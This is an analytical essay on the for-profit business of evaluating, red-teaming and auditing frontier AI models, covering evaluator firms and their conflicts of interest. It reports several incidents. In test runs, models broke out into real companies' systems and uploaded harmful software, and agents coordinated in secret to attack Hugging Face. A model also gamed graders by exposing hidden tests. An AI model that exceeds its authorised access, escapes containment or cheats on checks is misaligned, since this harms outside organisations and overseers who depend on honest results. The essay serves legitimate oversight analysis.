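# Third-party evaluation and auditing of frontier AI models as a for-profit business

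## Eric Ho's 2023 proposal

Third-party evaluation of AI is the testing of an AI model, or of its developer's practices, by an organisation outside both the developer and the government. In *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, posted on the web forum LessWrong on 14 December 2023, Eric Ho proposed that founders turn this work into a business. (Alignment is the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.) The post listed eleven kinds of company that might make money while reducing the risks of advanced AI. One would attack AI models to find their weaknesses. Another would test and audit the models, along with the companies that build and use them.

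Ho had co-founded RippleMatch, a recruiting company that had raised about $80 million and had roughly a tenth of the Fortune 500 as customers. He left it in 2023 because he was worried about catastrophic risk from AI. He presented the list as a brain dump and asked for feedback. Its forecasts are an experienced founder's guesses about what customers will pay for, and he gives very little reasoning for them.

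### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers are the companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A deployer uses a model that someone else made, such as a bank that builds a customer-service assistant on a developer's model. There are only a handful of frontier developers but a very large number of potential deployers.

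An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. To learn whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, a tester might set it a series of increasingly difficult practice break-ins and count how many it completes. In red-teaming, the tester plays the attacker and tries whatever might work, by hand or with a second model generating the attempts, until the model being tested does something its developer meant to prevent. An audit is an outsider's check of whether a company's claims are true and its practices meet a stated standard. Anyone curious about a model can buy a test of it, but an audit is worth little until people agree on the standard behind it.

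A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company that has ordinary shareholders but also names a public purpose in its charter. Its directors must weigh that purpose against profit. Most American startups with outside investors incorporate in Delaware, where only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty. The form therefore allows directors to put the purpose first more than it compels them to.

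### Why a company

Ho thought companies could draw on different money and different people, though he did not think them inherently better than nonprofits or government regulation. A nonprofit can grow only as fast as its donors give. A startup can raise venture capital from investors who buy shares in many young firms in the hope that a few become enormous, and far more of this money is available than AI safety donations. A company would also attract people who were eager to work on AI safety but suited to building products. Ho acknowledged that most venture-backed companies fail.

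Ho expected many such firms to begin with near-term problems customers already had and to work towards catastrophic risks later. Much of his argument depends on that second step, which he asserted more than he defended.

### The two services

Ho modelled the red-teaming company on penetration testing, in which a business hires outsiders to break into its own systems, within limits agreed beforehand, and report the weaknesses before a criminal finds them. Penetration testers use automated tools to catch known weaknesses and look for the rest by hand. Ho wanted to divide the work on language models in the same way. The company would build or adapt a language model, probably drawing on several frontier models, to produce hostile prompts in bulk, and the best human red-teamers available would do what it could not. They would mainly look for ways to misuse a model and for "jailbreaks", prompts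 that get it to drop its refusals. Both developers and deployers would pay for a subscription based on usage, which Ho expected to come in bursts.

The comparison to penetration testing is a good sales pitch, since large companies already have budgets for penetration tests, but the technical similarity is weaker. A penetration tester who finds a flaw can usually point to the faulty code or badly configured server, and the client repairs it. A jailbreak shows that a model fails on one of countless possible wordings, and training the model against that wording may not protect it from similar ones. This does little harm to the seller's business, because the client has reason to come back with every new version.

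The evaluation and auditing company would combine software with expert services, and Ho explained the software part by pointing to Vanta and SOC 2. SOC 2 is a reporting framework from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An independent accounting firm examines how a company protects its customers' data (who can log in to what, how staff handle incidents) and writes a report. Business customers often ask to see the report before they sign a contract, so software companies pay for one even where no law requires it. Vanta sells software that connects to a company's systems, continuously checks whether the right controls are in place, and gathers evidence for the accountants, who still write the report.

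Ho's AI version would track whether a company was following a list of required practices. It would also have experts who audited compliance and tested models for dangerous capabilities, and it would cover security, misuse and bias. But AI had no equivalent of SOC 2. In 2023 there was no settled standard for, say, how much help with a biological weapon a model could give before it failed.

Ho included deployers because those that train a model further on their own data can easily remove its refusals of harmful requests, sometimes without meaning to. Developers teach models these refusals largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its training. After a deployer retrains a model, a clean audit result for the developer's version is little evidence about the version in use. This is a sound argument for auditing companies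 that retrain models, but Ho applied it to all companies that deploy frontier models. It is much weaker for those that use a model unchanged.

### What he predicted

The forecasts are scattered through the post. These are the ones that later events can bear out or refute, along with his advice on legal form:

- Spending on risk and compliance will grow very quickly over the coming decade and take a mid to high single-digit percentage of all AI spending.
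- Developers will be a small market, but each contract could be large.
- An evaluation business will face heavy competition from nonprofits that work for free and from government audits that may be mandatory.
- Deployers will need audits too, and will pay for them.
- If auditing and dangerous-capability testing split into separate businesses, the auditor will have the better one, because capability testing will stay largely manual for some time.
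- A PBC is the right legal form.

Ho based the percentage on comparisons with finance and cybersecurity, and called it a guess. It would mean roughly $5 billion to $9 billion for every $100 billion of AI spending, though he didn't say whether that spending includes chips and data centres, which would change the sum enormously. The category is also much wider than third-party evaluation. It would include a bank's own compliance staff, lawyers and monitoring software, so the prediction could come true even if outside evaluators earned little. Banks also spend heavily on compliance because regulators punish them if they don't. *AI Safety Needs Startups*, another LessWrong post arguing for such companies, starts from the premise that markets price safety terribly and that firms cut corners without regulation. If so, Ho's prediction depends partly on how AI is regulated.

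This makes it odd that he counted government audits only as competition. Audits carried out by civil servants would compete with a private auditor, but a law requiring companies to hire private auditors, as company law commonly does for financial accounts, would create customers.

Ho preferred the PBC partly because of events in November 2023, when the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days under pressure from staff and investors. Ho thought the episode would make investors shy away from unusual governance, and that an organisation which posed little catastrophic risk itself would gain little from such governance anyway. His main protection against the pull of profit was to choose a business that made its money, as far as possible, by carrying out its mission. That is sensible advice for most companies, but Ho did not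 discuss the particular difficulty of auditing, which is that the client pays for the verdict and would like a favourable one.

### The reception on LessWrong

The most probing reply came from Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation that had been considering whether to be for-profit itself. He thought profitable safety work was possible but hard. He worried that a company might build a product to fund safety research, then drift towards favouring the product whenever the two competed for staff, because the company would fail without it.

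Hobbhahn's other example was an evaluation company, and it fits Ho's forecasts uncomfortably well. The founders set out to test the most capable models because those are the most likely to be dangerous. They discover that only a few organisations build such models, while many businesses with ordinary systems would pay well to have their own applications tested, so the company starts serving those businesses. Hobbhahn wrote that each step is easy to justify at the time as good for growth or hiring. By then, some of the investors have come only for the product, and some of the staff only want to ship it.

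Ho agreed, and replied that culture and investors mattered a great deal. He had forecast a small market among developers and a need for audits among all deployers, which could draw an auditing company toward deployers, as Hobbhahn described. How bad that shift would be depends on where the danger lies. If deployers who strip out safeguards can do serious harm, then auditing them is safety work. Hobbhahn's example assumes that the risk comes mostly from the newest and strongest models, in which case auditing deployers would be profitable but would distract from addressing that risk.

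Another commenter agreed that people could do better safety work if they never had to think about profit, but thought this was beside the point because somebody else would have to pay them and the field was short of funds. *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, an essay from the consultancy AE Studio on which Ho gave feedback, argues that founders focus on what their investors focus on, so the field needs investors willing to wait for long technical bets. Such investors would help with drift but not with a client's influence over its auditor.

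Another commenter liked the auditing idea but doubted that anyone could carry it out yet. They thought evaluations were closer to what accountants call a review, a lighter engagement than an audit, in which the accountant mostly asks questions and looks for anomalies. A real audit, they argued, would need a robust standard based on a theory of alignment, and no such theory existed. Ho did not reply, although the objection is central to the comparison with SOC 2. The commenter was probably asking for too much. Accountants audited companies long before economists agreed on what a firm is worth, and an auditor can check whether a developer kept its own written promises without a theory of alignment. But the objection does hold for the stronger claim that a model is safe, which is the one customers would most like to buy.

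### An earlier proposal

Another LessWrong post had already proposed AI auditing firms, published evaluation reports and outside red teams, with the same analogy to the cybersecurity firms that technology companies hire. It modeled these firms on the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that had tested OpenAI's GPT-4. Unlike Ho's post, it also argued that legislators would be more likely to require audits if competent auditors already existed, so someone should start training them immediately, on weaker models if necessary.

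The replies there were mixed. One commenter thought auditing was a great business for people with the technical skill. Another distrusted any company that claimed to evaluate a technology nobody yet understood. A third doubted that the profitable parts of alignment were the ones that most needed more people. A founder said he was already starting an AI safety company, Harmony Intelligence, as a PBC.

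### Goodfire

Ho ended his post by saying that he would start an organisation in the new year. He became co-founder and chief executive of Goodfire, which is not an auditor but works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer. His 2023 list had also included interpretability software, with a warning that the research was at an early stage. A commenter on the earlier LessWrong post had spent three months trying to build an interpretability business, and both a venture firm and the startup incubator Y Combinator had said that the ideas were not far enough along.

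Goodfire says in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* that it was founded because every frontier model is a black box that makes critical decisions in ways science does not understand well. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, the summary of an interview with Ho, uses the word "audit" to mean inspecting the network itself, not the conduct of the company that owns it.

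Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion in February 2026. By November, OpenAI had explored buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Goodfire reportedly declined. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would assess models from within OpenAI. Goodfire's task is to monitor and debug training runs, chiefly to help OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) remarked that this looked a lot like contract work.

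## Irregular and the companies that sell model testing

Irregular is an Israeli startup that has AI models attempt simulated cyberattacks before their developers release them. It is the company most similar to Ho's red-teaming firm. Dan Lahav, a former AI researcher at IBM, and Omer Nevo, who had worked at Google Research, founded it in 2023 as Pattern Labs. It kept a low profile until 17 September 2025, when it announced that it had raised $80 million and already had millions in annual revenue (Irregular, 2025).

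Irregular raised the money in two rounds, according to Calcalist's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*. The venture firm Sequoia invested $30 million. A few weeks later, Sequoia joined Redpoint Ventures, Swish Ventures and several individual investors, led by the chief executive of the security company Wiz, in a round of about $50 million. Irregular had 25 employees at the time. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) gives its valuation as $450 million, citing CNBC.

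The founders told Calcalist that their revenue came from the largest AI labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The British government was also a client, and Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* adds that researchers at Google DeepMind had used its platform. Developers describe their tests of a new model in a system card, and Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* notes that OpenAI's cards for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 cite Irregular's work. Ho expected this developer end of the market to have few customers but large contracts. The customers are few, but the size of the contracts is not public.

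### What a developer buys

A developer gives Irregular access to an unreleased model with reduced safeguards against misuse, so the test can measure what the underlying model can do. Irregular builds a simulated company network and gives the model a goal inside it. Many of these tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information.

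Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one such scenario, in which a dishonest employee at a medium-sized company wants sensitive data from a database and the model has to help. It must survey the company's systems, find the access keys, take the data and try to avoid detection. Before a release, Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations on the new model and at least one other for comparison, and usually has 48 to 72 hours to do it. The developer learns how far the new model can get on its own and how much further it gets than the older one.

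Ho had expected this kind of capability testing to stay largely manual. At Irregular, people still design the scenarios, but the runs are automatic, which is the only way to fit thousands of them into three days. With that many runs, people can't read most of what the models do. Software can't easily do the review for them, because ordinary security monitors raise an alarm at almost everything a model does in a hacking exercise, including the actions it is supposed to take.

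### The test breaches of 2026

Two mistakes led to the breaches. Some of Irregular's test machines could reach the live internet, although the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access. In one scenario, Irregular had also given its fictional target company a name that matched a real website's address. Its engineers normally check for such overlaps, but the site was little known and they missed it.

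In the great majority of runs the models stayed inside the simulated network, but in a handful they used the open connection to break into real organisations' systems. These incidents occurred over several months, although *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) dates them to May. Anthropic traced one case to January and the earliest of three others to April. Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) dates Meta's case to early July.

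Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. Claude Mythos 5, also from Anthropic, uploaded harmful software to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems ran the software, which stayed there for about an hour. Meta's model altered a website's database. Gemini stopped after identifying the companies as real.

Anthropic was the first to find the problem. It searched its own records after OpenAI disclosed an unrelated incident on 21 July, in which OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, found six that had reached real targets, and told Irregular on 27 July. The two victims that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of the month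 hadn't noticed anything.

Irregular's own investigation then found that the problem had affected other clients. It notified OpenAI on 29 July (OpenAI, 2026), and Globes reported that Meta also learned of its case from Irregular. An Irregular spokesperson later said that all the relevant labs knew by late July (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). Anthropic publicly disclosed its cases on 30 July, OpenAI on 4 August and Meta on 5 August. Google confirmed its own on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them. Google had not thought the breaches required public disclosure (The Irish Times, *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*, 2026).

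### A configuration error or bad conduct

Irregular treats the incident as a configuration error and stresses that no model had to break through a barrier to get online. The real website was also so poorly protected that most frontier models could have broken into it, and Irregular therefore concluded that the incident showed nothing notable about any particular model.

Anthropic made a similar judgment in July, when it described its three cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It revised that judgment in September, after finding a fourth case in transcripts its first search had missed and running experiments on the first three. In the experiments, its researchers restarted a model partway through a recorded run, changed the evidence available to it, and checked whether it behaved differently.

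The Mythos 5 results were the most worrying. During the original run, the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It went ahead much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. An unreleased research model had stopped on its own in the original run but kept going in most of the reruns, so the good outcome may have been luck.

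Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It also withdrew part of its July account, saying it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

These accounts are compatible. Anthropic agrees that a sealed environment would have prevented the breaches, but the open connection doesn't explain why some models stopped at a real target and others didn't. Anthropic's later account is more convincing on the models' conduct because it rests on experiments and makes the company's own products look worse. Irregular's argument about the weak website is mostly about how much skill the break-in took, which has little bearing on whether the model should have attempted it.

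Irregular also wrote that the issue came from a single evaluation scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's July report, where each of the three incidents happened in a different scenario. The same network fault could have affected all three, so Irregular may be right that there was one underlying problem. But the unlucky company name explains only part of the problem.

The exercises measured whether a model could reach the flag, but the test records also showed how it behaved along the way. That evidence had been there for months, but neither Irregular nor its clients had examined enough of the records to notice it. Anthropic admitted that it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, after the fact. For an outside judgement on the breaches, it turned to METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and gave it wide access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks.

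### Four developers, one supplier

Constantin argues that the breaches came from one faulty test environment, not from four labs independently losing control of their models, and so reveal a problem with managing a supplier more than what AI can do. This usefully corrects the impression left as the breaches came out one by one, but it leaves out the models' conduct. Four of the world's largest AI developers were relying on a company that, by August 2026, had about 35 employees. Because the market has so few buyers and needs such specialised skills, it will probably support only a few sellers, so this kind of dependence is likely to recur.

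Because the developers shared a supplier, Irregular knew who else had used the same tests and could warn OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic. With four separate suppliers, Anthropic's discovery might have helped nobody else. The drawback of sharing is that a mistake in one firm's tests can affect several developers' published results at once, so agreement among their system cards is weaker evidence than agreement among independent tests would be.

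Responsibilities were also unclear. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its partner. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that these evaluations typically had internet access. Irregular has since promised to document the setup of each test with its clients. In November Lahav said that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests, and mentioned time pressure. This suggests that the fault lay partly in the agreement between the labs and Irregular, and that a more careful technician would not have been enough to prevent it.

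A developer that pays another company to run a dangerous test can still be blamed when it goes wrong. Senator Blunt Rochester's office acknowledged in a letter (2026) that Irregular had misconfigured the test, but its questions were about Meta's safeguards, containment and monitoring.

### What the public could learn

On 7 August, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that he had asked Irregular whether any other clients were affected. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and declined to give details. If Irregular's later account is right, Google had already known for more than a week.

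Irregular also wrote in August that it had timed its report to follow public comments from all relevant customers, out of respect for their processes. Google did not publicly confirm its involvement until the following month. Whatever Irregular meant by "relevant", someone reading its report in August would have had no reason to suspect that a fourth developer was involved.

Security testers normally keep their findings confidential, because publicising clients' weaknesses would drive clients away and might help criminals. But a penetration tester's targets have consented to the test, and the organisations harmed by Irregular's tests had not. Those organisations eventually learned of the harm privately, while everyone else had to wait until each developer decided it was worth disclosing.

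The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also had an accident in the same weeks. It had deliberately given models internet access, and some of them took unauthorised actions outside the test. Its monitoring caught this on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute told OpenAI on 3 August and published its own report the next day, which it could do without a customer's permission.

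Irregular seems to have kept most of its business with the developers after the breaches. OpenAI said that it would continue the partnership, and Globes reported in August that Anthropic was still working with the company too. Anthropic paused all outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, but by 31 August it had resumed them under new conditions, which its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out. Testers should keep the environment offline by default and check that it is sealed before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for ways out, under close supervision, before the real test starts. In prompts, they should state what the model must not do ("You should not access the internet") instead of making claims about its surroundings that may turn out to be false. A monitor should watch every run and end any that goes out of bounds.

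These rules are sensible and partly provide the standard that AI testing lacked when Ho was writing. But they cover only how to run a test safely, and a client wrote them for its own evaluators. In August, Irregular promised a white paper on the same subject, but by early November it had not announced a publication date.

### Alice, Vals AI and the sellers to deployers

Other testing companies rely less on the developers. Alice, formerly ActiveFence, spent eight years cataloguing harmful material on the internet and now uses that knowledge to attack AI models. According to Dina (2026), in *Schwartz*, it raised $140 million on 25 August 2026, bringing its total funding to $280 million. Its chief executive put its valuation at close to $1 billion, while Israeli newspapers reported $700 million to $800 million.

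Alice tests models for Anthropic, Google and the Canadian developer Cohere before release. It also sells to businesses that use models. These businesses add their own rules to the developer's and run simulated attacks to look for data leaks and compliance gaps. This is very close to Ho's plan for one company to red-team for both developers and deployers.

Vals AI sells model evaluations, scoring models on tests it builds from the work of lawyers, bankers and other professionals. It keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them. Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation* reports that developers including OpenAI, Google and Meta have cited its scores, and that large businesses use them to choose between models. Most of its tests measure usefulness, but it is adding some for cybersecurity and other risks.

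The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led that round in August 2026. In *Investing in Vals*, its partners Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that every market eventually needs an independent scorekeeper, because sellers know more than buyers and have an incentive to overstate the quality of their products. They compare Vals to auditors and to the credit-rating agencies Moody's and S&P. The rating agencies are an awkward example because companies that issue bonds generally pay for their own ratings, and before the 2008 financial crisis the agencies gave top grades to mortgage securities that later collapsed. An outside scorekeeper solves the problem that Li and colleagues describe only if the seller's money doesn't influence the score, though Vals at least has customers among the buyers.

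HiddenLayer, which sells security software to businesses that use AI, raised $100 million in September 2026 (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). The money is for protecting AI systems, especially coding agents, while they run. A business can buy this protection without asking whether the underlying model is dangerous.

Security companies have bought several startups that tested models for the companies deploying them. Cisco agreed to buy Robust Intelligence in 2024, and the next year Palo Alto Networks agreed to buy Protect AI, F5 to buy CalypsoAI and Check Point to buy Lakera. Red-teaming then becomes one feature of a larger security product. This is good for the founders and probably for the customers, but it draws skilled people towards ordinary business applications, much as Hobbhahn had feared. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo,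 which makes red-teaming tools for companies that build on language models. Promptfoo can still help those companies test their products, but as an OpenAI subsidiary it can't be a third-party evaluator of OpenAI's models.

### Ho's spending forecast

Anthropic's accounts offer one way to try out Ho's percentage for risk and compliance. Fortune reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, that Anthropic's revenue for the quarter was $17 billion. Taking 5 to 9 percent of what its customers paid gives:

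- 0.05 × $17 billion = $0.85 billion a quarter
- 0.09 × $17 billion = about $1.5 billion a quarter

That is for one developer's customers alone, and it leaves out everything else that companies spend on AI.

The testing firms have disclosed nothing close to that scale. Irregular reported "millions in annual revenue" in September 2025. Vals says its revenue has grown eightfold compared with the whole of 2025, but gives no starting figure, so its revenue could still be small. If a testing firm now earned $50 million a year, a generous assumption, its quarterly revenue would be $12.5 million, or about 1.5 percent of the lower figure.

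This doesn't refute Ho's forecast, which covered a decade and much more than outside testing. No reliable public figure exists for the total or for outside testing alone, so nobody can say how close the market is to his percentage.

The funding rounds don't fill the gap, because funding is not revenue. Irregular, Alice, Vals and HiddenLayer raised $360 million between them in the rounds described here, less than half of the lower quarterly figure. Investors expect that money to last for years, and some of it will pay for products other than testing. They valued Irregular at $450 million when its annual revenue was in the millions, because they expected it to gain many more customers.

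## Apollo Research and METR: who pays the evaluator

Apollo Research, the evaluation organisation that Hobbhahn runs, began as a nonprofit in London in May 2023. Its founders wanted to find out whether AI models deceive the people who train them. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, was its fiscal sponsor, receiving donations on Apollo's behalf and taking legal responsibility for the project. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, recommended a grant of $2,178,700 for Apollo's general costs.

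On 20 January 2026 Apollo announced that it was leaving its sponsor to become a PBC, the legal form Ho had recommended. Apollo Research (2026) said, without giving figures, that demand for its safety research and evaluations was growing quickly, would keep growing as models became more capable, and would be hard for a nonprofit to meet at scale.

That explanation is incomplete, because a nonprofit can charge for evaluations and Apollo was already asking its clients to pay. However, a nonprofit can't sell shares. Apollo raised a seed round (a startup's first substantial investment) led by the venture firm 50Y, and said the money was for building products. So the conversion probably had more to do with the products than with the evaluations.

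Apollo's main product is Watcher, which monitors AI coding agents while they work. Apollo set up a separate team for it and planned to sell first to the companies furthest ahead in building or using agents, then to a broader market. In 2023 Hobbhahn warned that a company that builds a product to fund safety research may end up favouring the product. Apollo's answer is to keep the product and research teams separate, expand the research, and continue using donations to help fund some of that research and its governance work.

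Apollo Research no longer puts evaluations first when it presents itself. Its website now lists the "science of scheming" first, monitoring second and evaluation last. A model is scheming when it covertly works against its developer, and the science team studies how training produces that behaviour. When Apollo announced a San Francisco office in May 2026, it said the science and monitoring teams were hiring. The order on the website doesn't show how Apollo spends its money, but it fits a company whose investors funded a product.

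Apollo also reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission before other considerations. The board has three seats so far, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, holds the first mission seat. Mission directors would have one vote in three now and two in six later. They can object at board meetings, but the other directors can outvote them, and Apollo described no veto. It said it was still working on further safeguards.

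The new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuation firm. Donors had funded much of that work, so too low a price would have passed the value of their donations to shareholders.

### Apollo's conflict-of-interest rules

Two months before the conversion, Apollo published part of its internal policy in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It generally asks the organisations that hire it to pay a fair market price. This is a safeguard because a fee far above the going rate would be a gift, and an evaluator that works for free has to get its money elsewhere. But there are so few buyers and sellers that the market price is hard to determine.

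Apollo refuses work where the pay depends on the outcome, so a developer can't offer a bonus for a clean report or withhold the fee after a bad one. But the developer can still hire another evaluator for its next model. Even if unstated, that possibility puts more pressure on an evaluator with a handful of potential clients than on an accounting firm with thousands.

Apollo also takes no grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. As published, the rule doesn't cover investors in Apollo who also own shares in a developer, or sales of Apollo's monitoring software, Watcher, to developers. Income from those sales could matter more to Apollo than its evaluation fees. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict of interest as Enron's auditor. In the year before Enron collapsed, it earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. After the collapse,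 Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

Apollo bars staff with a financial interest in a developer from taking part in its evaluation. This rule is important because people in the field move between developers and evaluators and may keep shares in a former employer. It doesn't cover employees who hope to work for the developer or have friends who already do. Apollo also turns down work that would misrepresent its research, which gives it grounds to refuse a client that wants to publicise only the favourable parts of a result.

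None of these rules does much about access. The developer decides whether an outsider sees a model, which version, for how long, and with what information about its training. An evaluator that displeases the developer loses its access to the model as well as its income. An evaluator can refuse to give an assessment. Apollo's list of past evaluations records that it declined to formally assess Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But refusing only withholds an endorsement and doesn't get anyone a closer look at the model.

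### METR without the fee

METR began as the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that tested GPT-4. It is still a nonprofit and says it takes no funding from frontier developers. This means it doesn't have to fear losing a paying client, but it still depends on developers for access to their models.

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without the usual guardrails, and access to the model's raw written reasoning. On a series of software tasks, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In some tasks it hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests that would grade its work. In another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. The model cheated so often that its score depended heavily on how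 METR counted the cheating.

METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the summary. METR disclosed both facts at the top. OpenAI deserves credit for approving a summary that made its model look bad, but readers can't tell whether the draft was harsher or what OpenAI would have refused to release.

Two later investigations examined the developers' own affairs more closely. In August METR published a *Brief independent investigation* of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. METR needed records of what the agents had written and done, because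 a test of the finished model's skill would have revealed very little of this.

In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

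The review was very useful because it agreed with the client's verdict but gave reasoning that undercut it. An evaluator that wanted to be invited back could have published the agreement and softened the rest. Still, two critical reports don't prove that unpaid evaluators are more willing to criticize than paid ones, since METR and Apollo also differ in their staff, methods and questions.

METR has its own ties to the companies it examines. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and the field is small enough that evaluators and developers often share former colleagues and friends. Refusing money doesn't remove those ties. METR's notice about OpenAI's approval partly addresses such doubts, because readers can see which constraint applied to which report. But they can't learn from it whether the evaluators went easier on people they knew, and METR still investigates only where a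 developer lets it in.

The developer's staff also take risks when they talk to an evaluator. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" in handling sensitive information. It told the Associated Press that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR.

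### Why Apollo wants evaluators inside

Until recently, outside evaluators usually received a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. Developers use their models internally long before release, and a misaligned model could do serious damage during that period, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Apollo's example is the Hugging Face break-in, which began much earlier in development than final testing would have covered. The danger also depends on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and testing the model alone cannot check those. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it otherwise would.

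Apollo Research admits that the case for assessing models during training is less certain. Doing so is worthwhile only if scheming is easier to detect then than in the finished model. A model might reveal a bad tendency halfway through training and later learn to hide it, or it might never reveal the tendency, in which case testing at either stage would miss it. Apollo thinks the first possibility is likely but is very unsure, and it argues that even a plausible chance justifies starting now. That is reasonable while the work takes only a few people's time, but it is a weak basis for trusting an assessment that finds no scheming.

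Apollo's remedy is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a developer for months with access close to an employee's. The idea gained support in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to pace frontier AI development. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the first step was to be embedded evaluators with access to training, testing and deployment. Anthropic pledged to admit them. On 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

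Ten days later, OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle is that the company should have time to fix what assessors find before they publish it, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers commonly accept such a delay so that criminals can't exploit a flaw before it's fixed. The case for delay is weaker when assessors find that a company's monitoring was poor for six months, because fixing it later doesn't change what happened.

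### The terms of the OpenAI pilot

Apollo's pilot with OpenAI began with an announcement on 16 November. Under the plan in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people would work within OpenAI for four months and investigate four questions:

- Does training reward models for subverting their developer's controls?
- Can demanding tests provoke them into doing it?
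- Have they done it while OpenAI's own staff were using them?
- Would the reasoning behind such behaviour be detectable?

Each question tests a claim that, according to Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), every developer must be able to make with confidence to continue safely. This makes the work's structure more like an audit's, because the evaluator checks stated claims instead of looking for anything that seems bad. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had already described outside testing partly as a way to confirm the company's safety claims.

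Apollo plans two public reports, one on training and one on the other three questions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can also describe the conditions of its work and the questions it couldn't assess, a right it calls "meta-transparency". These terms are much better than Irregular's practice of waiting for its clients to disclose an incident.

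The rule on conversations is stricter. Apollo, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week, and Apollo had neither logs nor OpenAI's confirmation, the public would learn only that Apollo had asked about something and got no statement. The rule protects OpenAI from publication of an employee's mistake or rumour, but it most restricts information that was never logged.

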